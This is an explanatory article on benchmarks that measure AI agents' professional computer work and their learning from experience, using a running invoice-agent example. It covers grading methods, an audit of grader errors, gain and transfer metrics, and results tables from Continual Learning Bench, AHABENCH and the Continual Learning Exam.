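The tasks had to be substantial. Sun and colleagues rejected applying a colour filter to a video as too narrow, but accepted moving a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. The tasks also had to be checkable. Designing a game with monsters didn't qualify, but reproducing an existing one did, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Such comparisons make grading more reliable, but they can't test whether an agent can invent a game, which is what game designers are paid to do.

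The collection has 1,490 task instances, some of which use the same procedure with different data. The researchers released 150, kept 1,017 private so that developers couldn't train on them, and had not finished checking the other 323. The table shows the percentage of public tasks that each of five agents fully completed. The same model can appear with different harnesses. ALE-Claw is a simple harness that the researchers built.

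| Harness and model | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55) | Last-Exam (38) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 34.3 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 2.6 | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The Last-Exam column contains the tasks that the researchers reserved as the hardest, and 2.6% means one success in 38. The Full-Spectrum column is a better guide to professional work in general because it includes a task from every subfield. The difference between the last two rows shows that the harness can matter a good deal, although the choice of model made about three times as much difference across the whole benchmark.

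About three-quarters of Claude Code's failures with Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly lacked knowledge of the field. Without it, the agent often wrote its own script instead of using the software a professional would have chosen. An agent could perhaps acquire some of this knowledge on the job.

### How graders decide what counts

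A final-state check examines the state of the system after the agent finishes. For the invoice agent, a program could look up the saved record and compare the supplier, amount and tax code with the correct values. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it might reject a correct entry because the supplier's name lacks "Ltd", or miss an accidental change elsewhere.

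Checkpoints divide the result into parts, so an agent gets some credit for unfinished work. The grader in *OSWorld 2.0* applies all of them to the final state and doesn't require the steps to be done in a particular order. An agent can therefore reach a good result in different ways, but it can also get an early step wrong and still earn credit for later ones. Sun and colleagues often add a condition that the agent must meet to earn any credit. For example, an agent that plans the path of a cutting tool scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the finished surface would be. A benchmark of invoice entry could likewise give zero to an agent that pays the wrong supplier.

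Reports, designs and emails can be good in too many ways to be graded by comparison with a single correct answer. Graders can instead use a rubric, a written list of criteria. In GDPval, human experts judge the work. Their verdicts are closer to what the profession would accept, but expert grading costs much more than running a program.

A model judge is cheaper than an expert and can interpret screenshots, as CUAJudge did when it graded practice attempts for retraining. Benchmark designers disagree about how far to trust such judges. In *OSWorld 2.0*, model judges determine 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of any task's score. Sun and colleagues use a model judge only when they can't find a fixed check. Aggarwal and colleagues use one throughout CUA-World, and report that its checklist verdicts agreed with people more reliably than programmed checks did. They compared the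 two methods on their own tasks, so the result may not hold for others.

### How often a recorded failure is wrong

Dong and colleagues audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They had GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately review the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models' answers differed, without seeing those answers.

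They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. In 16 cases the grader had rejected a successful attempt, and in seven the task was broken. Another five were unclear.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Success rejected | Task broken | Wrong verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
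| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7 |

In WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but still failed because the grader compared the wording of answers too strictly. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one agent ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery.

The rates for individual benchmarks are based on few attempts, and even the overall rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. The share of verdicts called wrong also varied by reviewer, from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 attempts that all of them judged.

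Wrongly recorded failures distort low scores the most. Suppose 10.7% of recorded failures are really successes, as in this sample. If an agent is recorded as failing 80 tasks out of 100, between eight and nine of those are successes, and its score should be almost 29 instead of 20. If it is recorded as failing only 20, about two are successes, and its score should be about 82 instead of 80. However, Dong and colleagues did not look for failures that graders had passed, which would make scores too high. They also didn't audit *OSWorld 2.0*, CUA-World or *Agents' Last Exam*, so the error rates they found may not apply to these newer benchmarks.

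Experts also make mistakes when they write tasks. For *APEX-Agents*, people who had not worked on the tasks redid 96 of them, a fifth of the total, and found a minor problem in 10%. The original estimates averaged 1.70 hours per task, but the work took an average of 1.37. Human times in other benchmarks may be off by a similar amount if they are estimates that nobody checked by redoing the tasks.

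### Realism, repeatability and cost

Tests on the live web are realistic, but scores from different runs aren't comparable if a site changes or blocks an agent between runs. Copied websites avoid this problem but leave out much of the disorder of real ones. Free software is easy to run on hundreds of machines at once, but many firms use commercial packages.

Benchmark developers face a similar choice about whether to publish their tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* published all its tasks and scoring programs, so outsiders can look for faults, but developers can also train agents on the answers. Sun and colleagues kept most of their tasks private, so others have to trust that those tasks are sound.

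Long tasks are also expensive to run. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best *OSWorld 2.0* run, or roughly $7,800 for all 108 tasks. Sun and colleagues report that testing Codex with GPT-5.5 on all three of their public groups cost $570, while testing Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 cost about $2,400. These figures exclude the experts' time. A single run also gives little idea of how much an agent's results vary by chance.

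### Every task starts from scratch

The invoice agent would have little chance to learn in any of these three benchmarks. As in MacAgentBench, nothing the agent saves on the computer during one task carries over to the next. Sun and colleagues' simple harness leaves out long-term memory because separate tasks don't require it.

This prevents an agent's mistake in one task from spoiling the next, keeps its score from depending on the order of the tasks, and lets researchers run many tasks at the same time. But it also means that an agent that can learn from its work may score no better than one that can't. If the invoice agent spent twenty minutes finding the purchase order numbers, it would get credit for finding them, but the benchmark wouldn't measure whether it found them faster the next day.

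To measure continual learning, a benchmark needs later tasks in which the agent can use what it learned earlier. Keeping the agent's notes between unrelated tasks would not be enough, because a lesson about expense claims is of little use for editing a video. *Continual Learning Exam* is therefore built around connected assignments.

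## How to measure learning separately from ability

Suppose a benchmark gives the invoice agent forty related invoices, and its score rises from 0.5 on the first ten to 0.7 on the last ten. The agent may have learned from the early invoices, or the last ten may have been easier, with no foreign currencies and only one department each. A high score throughout wouldn't prove learning either, since a strong model could enter all forty correctly without retaining anything from earlier invoices.

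Researchers can deal with both problems by running the same agent twice on the same invoices. In the stateful run, the agent keeps its experience from earlier invoices. In the stateless run, the researchers wipe that experience before each invoice. The difficulty of the invoices and the model's prior ability are the same in both runs, so the difference between the two scores shows what the experience contributed, apart from chance variation.

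### Gain and normalised gain

On task t, the gain is:

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

Here r is the score, which researchers often call the reward. If the agent scores 0.9 on the twelfth invoice with its notes and 0.6 without them, its gain on that invoice is 0.3. A negative gain means the experience made the agent worse.

Raw gains are hard to compare between agents that start at different levels, because an agent that already scores 0.95 out of 1 can gain at most 0.05. Normalised gain divides the average gain by the room the agent had for improvement:

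normalised gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

Education researchers had used this measure before, including in a 1998 survey of six thousand physics students. The table applies it to two invoice agents, with a maximum score of 1.

| | Stateless mean | Stateful mean | Gain | Room for improvement | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
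| Agent B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

A firm that needs its invoices entered this month should choose Agent B, because it does the work better. But Agent A is better at learning. With experience, it closed a quarter of the gap between its starting score and a perfect score, while B closed only a tenth of its own gap.

Normalised gain becomes unreliable when an agent's starting score is close to the maximum. An agent that rises from 0.98 to 0.99 has a normalised gain of 0.5, twice that of agent A, although the improvement could come from one invoice in a hundred. A benchmark therefore needs tasks on which agents start well below the maximum.

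A benchmark that gives an agent time to practise still needs a comparison to separate learning from ability. In Epoch AI's game benchmark, EBR, a model plays eight practice games and then two scored games, and the better score counts. A model that was already good at the game could score well without learning anything from the practice. Epoch AI also measures the gain over runs with part of the set-up removed, but since September 2026 it has analysed those results internally instead of publishing them as charts.

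### Three conditions for a test of learning

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench, the source of the earlier comparison of memory systems, around the difference between stateful and stateless runs. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) rejects chaining existing benchmarks together because their problems are independent by design.

A task has to meet three conditions to enter Continual Learning Bench:

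- **Headroom:** agents start well below the maximum, and what they need to learn is specific to the task, so a model can't already know it from training.
- **Shared structure:** the problems have something in common that the agent can discover and use again, but nobody tells the agent what it is.
- **A way to learn:** earlier problems produce information that helps with later ones, such as error messages or test results.

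Entering invoices in a well-known accounting package might not test learning on the job, because a model may have learned to use the package during training. A firm's private rule about purchase order numbers would be new to the model. To test learning, the rule would also have to apply to many invoices, and the package would have to reject entries that break it or give some other clue to the rule.

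The benchmark has six tasks, each made up of a series of problems, with 301 problems in total.

| Task | Problems | What the agent can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database Exploration | 40 | How an unfamiliar database stores its data | Correct answers after few queries |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 | Which radio channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Reporting the right parts of the spectrum |
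| Codebase Adaptation | 19 | How two software projects are organised | Fixing bugs in few steps |
| Cohort Studies | 20 | Which traits predict survival from a fictional disease | Estimates that beat a simple average |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of each opponent | Profit per hand |
| Sales Prediction | 12 | How sales grow for different furniture and cities | Small forecasting errors |

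Two authors checked every task against the conditions. Two or three specialists in the task's field then judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early problems would help with later ones, and whether an agent could improve measurably over the series. Each specialist spent an average of 2.14 hours per round of review. The agents in these tasks work with commands, tools and structured text, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well they learn from screens.

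The bug fixes in Codebase Adaptation come from an existing benchmark, SWE-bench. Asawa and colleagues selected issues from the same two projects over a limited period. They scored agents on the number of steps they took, because an agent that remembers where the main code and tests are can fix the next bug in fewer steps. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) had already arranged coding issues by project and compared agents with and without stored experience. It covers only coding, and Asawa and colleagues say its pass-or-fail score leaves too little headroom to test frontier systems.

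### Forty questions about a strange database

In Database Exploration, an agent answers questions about Amazon products and reviews. The database contains 50,000 products from each of three categories. Asawa and colleagues made it awkward to use. They shortened the column names, for example to "vrf" for verified purchases. They stored electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars, and left out certain tables for some categories. They also added misleading columns, including an outdated average rating that exists for only 30% of office products.

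The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. If its answer is correct, it scores:

r = 1 − (queries used / 15)

One question asks how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that has noted the right table and column needs one query and scores about 0.93. Without notes, it would have to find them first and might need three queries, scoring 0.80, so the notes would add about 0.13 to its score. A wrong answer scores zero, so if the agent answers wrongly without its notes, they add about 0.93.

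After 20 questions, a migration changes the database. Besides adding the price column described earlier, it splits the dates of musical instrument reviews into a year and a month, and deletes 30% of the original timestamps. It also renames an old table of product attributes and removes some of its rows, because a new table has replaced it. The agent then has to work out which notes to keep, since if it forgot everything it would have to rediscover facts that are still true, and if it trusted all its notes it would use incomplete data.

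Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, learned the most on this task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, it scored 22.05 out of 40 in the stateful run and 8.20 in the stateless one. Its normalised gain was (22.05 − 8.20) / (40 − 8.20), or 43.6%.

The maximum of 40 would require answering every question, including the first, without looking at the database, which no learner could do without cheating. Similarly, a perfect score on Codebase Adaptation requires fixing every bug in a single step. Even excellent learners will therefore have normalised gains well below 100% on these tasks. Asawa and colleagues haven't yet published human scores for comparison.

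### Twelve systems

The researchers tested twelve combinations of a model and a way of keeping experience. These included the full history, notepad, Mem0 and ACE systems, and also Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which both summarise their history when it gets long. Each combination did the stateful run five times, except Codex, which mostly did it once.

The table shows average results across the six tasks, ordered by normalised gain. Normalised reward compares the stateful score with GPT-5.4's score without memory, so a negative figure means the system did worse than that even with its experience. The costs are for one complete run.

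| System | Model | Normalised gain (%) | Normalised reward (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | $31.5 |
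| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 | $15.2 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, but its gains varied widely by task. Calculated from the published totals, its normalised gains were about 71% on Sales Prediction, 23% to 25% on the database, radio and coding tasks, 7% on Cohort Studies and 3% on poker. Without Sales Prediction, its average would be about 16%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that reliable learning from experience remains an open problem, and the uneven results support that conclusion.

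They also conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The full history clearly did better than ACE, and better than the notepad with two of the three models that used both. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as the full history did. Mem0 gained more on the database, coding and poker tasks, while the full history gained more on the other three and finished with a higher average score. The result is better evidence against using an elaborate memory system by default than against such systems in general.

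Experience sometimes hurt performance. In poker, five of the twelve systems won less with their history than without it. Over 120 hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets) when it played each hand without notes from earlier ones, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. Its opponents changed during the series, so a note about one opponent could lead it to bet badly against the next.

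Newer models have since replaced those tested. In late November 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard still listed only the same twelve systems, with no entry for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Its averages also differed from the paper's, so small differences in rank mean little. The top gain on the leaderboard was 24.1%, shared by the full history and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 with a notepad gained 15.6%, compared with 7.8% in the paper.

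Asawa and colleagues shorten the benchmark's name to CL-Bench, which is easy to confuse with CL-bench, a different benchmark spelled with a lowercase "b". The latter tests whether a model can learn from material supplied in its context, not whether an agent improves over a series of tasks.

### Gain after a change and between changes

Two agents can have the same gain for different reasons. One may adapt quickly to each new version of the software but lose the benefit when the next version arrives, while the other adapts slowly but retains more from one version to the next. To distinguish these cases, Asawa and colleagues split normalised gain into plasticity (adapting to the new version) and stability (retaining what was learned earlier).

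They count the gain on the first problem after each change as stability, because the agent has had no feedback under the new conditions and has to rely on what it learned earlier. The gain on all the other problems counts as plasticity. The two parts add up to the normalised gain:

stability part = (share of first problems × their average gain) / room for improvement

plasticity part = (share of other problems × their average gain) / room for improvement

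Suppose agent A's average gain of 0.15 came from 20 invoices, with a new form introduced at invoice 11. Invoices 1 and 11 are then the first problems. The agent gains nothing at invoice 1, where it has no experience to draw on, and 0.12 at invoice 11, so its average gain on first problems is 0.06. On the other 18 invoices, it gains an average of 0.16. First problems make up 0.1 of the invoices and the rest make up 0.9. With room for improvement of 0.60, the stability part is 0.1 × 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.01 and the plasticity part is 0.9 × 0.16 / 0.60 = 0.24, for a total of 0.25.

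The stability part is small partly because the form changed only once. Even if the agent had entered invoice 11 perfectly, the stability part would have been only 0.05. Both parts therefore depend on how often the benchmark changes conditions, which makes them most useful for comparing agents on the same tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability in the tests. Claude Code and the full-history systems were generally better at adapting between changes, although GPT-5.4 with its full history carried almost nothing over when the conditions changed. None of these agents changed its weights, so the trade-off between stability and adaptation doesn't depend on retraining. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) explain in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that the trade-off returns in stored notes because old and new experiences compete for the limited space in the model's context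 when the harness retrieves them.

### Backward and forward transfer

Gain shows whether earlier experience helped with the current task. It doesn't directly show how the agent's performance on earlier tasks has changed, so measuring that requires retesting the agent on those tasks.

Suppose the invoice agent learns to handle ordinary invoices, then credit notes, then invoices split between departments. The firm tests it on all three tasks before it starts and after each stage, without letting it learn from the tests.

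| | Ordinary invoices | Credit notes | Split invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After ordinary invoices | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| After credit notes | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After split invoices | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. It compares the final score on each earlier task with the score just after the agent learned it. If Rᵢ,ⱼ is the score on task j after stage i, and there are T tasks, then:

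backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (R_T,ⱼ − Rⱼ,ⱼ), for tasks j = 1 to T − 1

Here the agent's score fell from 0.60 to 0.50 on ordinary invoices and from 0.60 to 0.57 on credit notes, so backward transfer is (−0.10 − 0.03) / 2 = −0.065. The agent has forgotten some of what it learned. A positive value would mean later work had improved its performance on the earlier tasks.

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a task the agent has yet to practise. It compares the score just before that stage with the score before any learning:

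forward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (Rⱼ₋₁,ⱼ − R₀,ⱼ), for tasks j = 2 to T

The agent's score on credit notes rose from 0.30 to 0.38 before it had processed any, and its score on split invoices rose from 0.20 to 0.30. Forward transfer is the average of these gains, (0.08 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.09.

An average can hide a serious loss. If the agent had improved at credit notes by as much as it worsened at ordinary invoices, backward transfer would be zero, even though the agent would be handling most of the firm's post worse than before. Xue and colleagues' agent, for example, had the best average across six applications but lost most of its improvement in Impress. The firm should therefore look at the whole matrix.

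Filling in the matrix takes many extra tests, so researchers sometimes retest only at a few points. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) introduces new command-line tasks in phases and tests each updated agent on both the old and new ones. RELAI-VCL, one of the methods it examines, rejects any change to the harness that helps with new tasks but makes the agent fail tasks it used to solve. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* criticizes memory tests that run only after the memory is complete, because they can't show how the memory changed or what was lost as it was built.

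### Controlling what one task can teach the next

If an agent does not improve over a series of tasks, it may be a poor learner, or the series may have contained nothing useful to learn. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) addresses this ambiguity by controlling how the tasks are related.

Some series of tasks are designed to let the agent reuse a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from an earlier task. For the invoice agent, the first task might be to find a purchase order number, the second to enter an invoice that needs one, and the third to split such an invoice between departments. Shu and colleagues, who build series like this, contrast them with "naive streams", which put tasks in a series without ensuring that anything carries over.

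The experiments tested different kinds of memory on coding, research and language reasoning. The naive streams did little to distinguish good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled streams showed more clearly which designs could take in new information. This supports Asawa's objection to chaining ordinary benchmarks together.

But a firm's real work is partly like a naive stream. An expense claim may follow an unrelated invoice, and the agent then has to avoid applying the wrong lesson. Shu and colleagues often found only small gains on naive streams and on separate tests held back from the series, and sometimes the memory made the agent worse. A good result on a carefully linked series therefore shows that an agent can reuse a lesson, but it may overstate how much the agent would improve at a firm.

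*ContinualSkillBench* also links its tasks, but orders them from easiest to hardest. An agent's score might fall over such a series even while it is learning, so the score needs to be compared with the agent's score when it does each task independently. Working through the tasks in order generally helped, although the benefit varied considerably between models and subjects.

### A fixed test after different experiences

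*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the final test the same and changes what the agent experiences before it. It does this with puzzles and computations, and adds a simulated business to test whether an agent can keep working well for a year.

Each puzzle is a short, incomplete story with a hidden explanation. The agent asks up to 20 questions, and then a model awards up to 70 points for a correct explanation and 30 for asking efficiently. The researchers compare an attempt made without seeing any other solutions with an attempt at the same story after the agent has seen the solutions to the other six. Neither attempt includes a hint. Seven stories in four languages, each repeated three times, give up to 84 comparisons per model.

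| Model | Cold score | After six other stories | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.62 | 44.42 | +2.80 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.49 | 37.06 | +12.57 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.21 | 36.29 | +4.08 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.38 | 18.54 | −3.84 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.40 | 15.33 | +5.93 |

Gemini and Qwen resemble the two invoice agents. Gemini was better at solving the final puzzles, but Qwen learned more from the earlier ones. Out of a possible 100 points, Gemini's normalised gain is about 5% and Qwen's is about 17%. Only Qwen's gain was clearly distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from 7.42 to 20.00 points. The evidence on Kimi is especially weak because safety filters and other failures left only 37 usable comparisons.

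During the six earlier stories, Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen parts of a model dialogue as a hint, and made the hint shorter each time. Qwen's score fell from about 86 on the first story to 37 on the last. The comparison with the cold attempts shows that Qwen had learned something, but that this raised its score much less than losing the hints lowered it. A graph of the scores alone would have suggested that Qwen was getting worse.

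In the computation test, a person teaches the agent with one example, and the agent then has to do the same kind of computation on a new input. Full teaching includes the answer to the example, an explanation and working code, while answer-only teaching includes just the answer. Qwen solved 94.0% of 50 new inputs after full teaching and 6.0% after answer-only teaching. GPT-5.4 solved 78.0% and 34.0%, respectively. Unanswered attempts count as failures, so running out of time also lowered the scores.

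An accountant could teach the invoice agent in the same two ways, by correcting one wrong tax code without comment or by explaining how to find the right one. The results suggest that the explanation would help much more. However, full teaching also gives the agent code that it can adapt, so the test partly measures how well it follows a supplied procedure. The example also stays in the agent's context during the final question, so the test measures in-context learning. The agent would still need to store the lesson to use it the next day.

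In the simulated business, each agent runs a vending machine for a year. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended one set of runs with a profit of $495, although its running total averaged −$10 over the year because it recovered late. A firm would want to know this, since an agent that learns late in the year has already made months of mistakes. But the test doesn't compare the agent with one that has had its experience wiped, so it can't show how much of the recovery came from learning. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) uses series of machine-learning projects to measure separately how earlier work affects an agent's starting point, its search for a solution and the final result. The invoice agent, for example, could start with better notes and still make the same number of errors.

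### Baselines, order and leaked answers

A large gain can come from a bad stateless run. In Cohort Studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all twelve systems and the lowest final score. It scored −0.78 with experience and about −1.58 in its stateless run. The same model scored about +0.58 in the stateless run of the full-history system. Neither stateless run had any experience to draw on, so the difference must come from chance or from the notepad system's instructions. Part of the notepad system's gain may therefore reflect a low baseline rather than learning.

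Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once but averaged most stateful scores over five runs. In their results for individual tasks, the gain has the same margin of error as the stateful score, so that margin leaves out chance variation in the baseline. Repeating the stateless run would make the gains more reliable. A firm should also compare a learning agent with the best fixed agent it could use, perhaps one with a page of instructions from the accountant, because a learning agent can improve on its own stateless score and still do worse than the fixed agent.

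The order of the tasks affects only the stateful run. If the invoice agent meets a rare exception before it has learned the usual procedure, it may store the exception as a general rule and apply it to the next ten invoices. Asawa and colleagues therefore shuffle the problems between runs where the task allows it, but keep changes such as the database migration in the same place. Reporting the results for each order would show how much an agent's learning depends on the order.

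An earlier task can also give away the answer to a later one. If the same invoice appears twice, the agent can copy its previous entry without having learned how to enter invoices. In the poker task, the cards are the same in every run of the benchmark, so an agent that kept its memory from a previous complete run could know how the hands would end. Wiping the memory between complete runs prevents that. Cheng and colleagues prevent simpler copying by teaching the agent a computation and then testing it on a new input. In ordinary work, remembering an answer, such as a supplier's tax number, is often useful. Recall becomes a problem when researchers present it as evidence that the agent can handle a new supplier.

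### Short series, hidden costs and missing methods

The tasks in Continual Learning Bench have between 12 and 120 problems. At 200 invoices a day, the invoice agent would finish even the longest series in less than a day. Asawa accepts that these are "medium horizon tasks" and may not test the full-history approach hard enough. Over several months, the history would outgrow the model's context, and a system that selects or summarises it might do better. But that system would also have more time to accumulate outdated notes, so longer tests could favour either approach.

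Neither gain nor reward includes the cost of learning. Gemini 3 Flash with its full history achieved almost twice ACE's gain for about an eighth of the price. The database task rewards an agent for making fewer queries, but doesn't penalize it for rereading a long history before each one. An invoice agent could look more efficient on such a test while costing the firm more. Asawa therefore recommends comparing reward, gain and cost together, without combining them into a single score.

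The tests also leave out agents that learn by changing their weights. Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that keep experience in the context or in stored notes, and Shu and colleagues likewise compared forms of memory. Cheng and colleagues would allow retrained agents, but they published results only for models with fixed weights. So we can't tell from the success of the full-history approach whether retraining would work better.

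The same comparison could include a retrained agent, provided the stateless run restored its original weights before every task. But a benchmark with 12 or 120 problems would give most training methods very little to train on. ACuRL, for example, used 28,800 practice attempts for each application. Asawa says he is most excited about methods that update the weights, and he plans to add some to the benchmark along with longer tasks. To compare weight updates fairly with notes, researchers would have to decide how much practice each agent may have outside the test.

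## The Continual Learning Exam, a test made of linked work assignments

Zhao and colleagues released the *Continual Learning Exam* in October 2026. It arranges work from real jobs into a task stream, an ordered series in which earlier tasks can teach something useful for later ones. Five assignments from the same job form a ladder, and an agent has to pass each one to reach the next. The earlier *Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun and colleagues, also uses projects collected from practitioners, but an agent does each project separately.

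More than 50 professionals, including accountants, engineers and financial analysts, wrote 120 ladders based on their own work. The 600 assignments, or levels, cover 89 roles in 12 fields, and 92 of them are in Chinese. They come with 19 simulated applications and 23,981 real files, which still contain duplicate records and conflicting information. The professionals also wrote 16,125 rubric items for grading the work, about 27 per level.

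### Five assignments about one processor

In one ladder, the agent plays an engineer who checks processor designs. The team's chip contains an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Ibex's developers have since fixed several bugs, and the team has to decide what to do about them.

1. The team lead asks what moving to the latest version would cost. The agent lists every change to the core's connections and settings, works out which fixes affect the team's chip and its prototype, and emails a workbook with a short note. The rubric has 25 items.
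2. The firmware lead asks on Slack whether the chip counts completed instructions correctly. Using its list of fixes from level 1, the agent runs a test program on a simulation of the team's core, measures the errors and explains them (26 items).
3. The team decides to keep the old core and patch it. One fix needs a signal that the old core lacks, which the agent should know from level 1, so it has to adapt that fix. It then repeats the tests from level 2 before and after patching, and shows that nothing else has changed (28 items).
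4. A security architect has to approve the patched core. The agent rechecks its list of fixes for a new prototype, tests which security fixes matter on the team's core, and makes sure the patches from level 3 still work (32 items).
5. Customers need a notice about faults in two chips already on sale, one of which has an even older core. The agent repeats the tests from levels 2 and 4 on that core, finds out when each fault first appeared, and corrects an existing draft wherever the measurements contradict it (36 items).

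The agent can't reach level 2 with a bad list of fixes, provided the grader detects the mistakes. This is a good reason to make each level depend on passing the previous one, although doing so complicates the results.

### What should carry over

Zhao and colleagues connect the levels through five kinds of knowledge. The invoice agent could use all of them:

- Tools and skills, such as how to import a batch of invoices into the accounting package.
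- Data from earlier assignments, such as last month's list of unpaid invoices.
- Strategy, such as checking for duplicates before adding up a total.
- User context, such as the accountant's preference for totals without tax.
- Domain knowledge, such as the rule for deciding which financial year an invoice belongs to.

An agent that reuses data from an earlier level hasn't necessarily learned anything. In 88 of the 120 ladders, the instructions or rubric for a later level refer to a file from an earlier one. Files and application records stay in place throughout a ladder, so an agent that had lost all its notes could still open the workbook it made at level 1. Remembering the accountant's preference is better evidence of learning, unless the agent can find that preference again by searching old emails.

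Before including a ladder, the developers reviewed it in two stages. An AI agent first checked that the files were authentic, that nothing gave away the answers, that a grader could verify every rubric item, and that later levels drew on earlier ones. It also attempted the whole ladder. The ladder's author revised it until the agent recommended accepting it. Two randomly chosen people then reviewed the ladder independently, and it went back to the author if either rejected it.

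### One long run

Each agent works through all 120 ladders in the same order. Its weights stay fixed, but its harness keeps memories and skills throughout. Files and applications reset with each ladder. An agent can therefore apply a lesson from an accounting ladder to an engineering one, though probably only a general lesson, such as how to check its work before submitting it.

An agent passes a level only if it meets every rubric item. If it fails a level, the ladder ends and all remaining levels also count as failures.

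Zhao and colleagues ran each system through the whole benchmark twice. In the first run, the agent could submit once per level and learned only whether it had passed. In the second, an agent that failed also learned which category of the rubric it had failed, and could revise its work and submit once more. It never saw the individual rubric items or the reference answers. An AI agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash graded the work by comparing the submitted files and application records with the results the researchers had specified.

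### Five tiers of learning ability

The harness determines how an agent retains experience, but it can leave some of the decisions to the model. Zhao and colleagues define five tiers by how much the agent decides for itself. Each tier includes the abilities of the tiers below it.

1. Fixed rules determine what the agent learns from, when it updates and what it keeps.
2. The agent makes these decisions itself while doing a given kind of task.
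3. It adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar fields, without people designing a new procedure for each.
4. It researches a problem that someone else supplies, designing its own investigations and checking the findings.
5. It also chooses which problems to research.

The invoice agent is at the first tier if the harness requires it to write a note after every rejected invoice. It moves towards the second tier when it decides which rejections to write notes about. Zhao and colleagues see Codex and Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work, as first-tier systems with some signs of the second.

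The paper describes the benchmark as a foundation for evaluating all five tiers, but its results don't place any system in a tier. The benchmark supplies every assignment, so an agent can't choose its own problems. The paper's subtitle also mentions recursive self-improvement, but the share of levels an agent passes can't show whether it has become better at learning.

### Results for 17 systems

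The table gives percentages of all 600 levels for each run, followed by the percentage of ladders finished in the second run and that run's cost.

| Harness | Model | Levels, first run | Levels, second run | Ladders finished | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 | $721 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 | $506 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 | $211 |
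| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.8 | 33.2 | 12.5 | $83 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.3 | 25.3 | 8.3 | $34 |
| Hermes-Agent | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3 | 33.7 | 15.8 | $395 |
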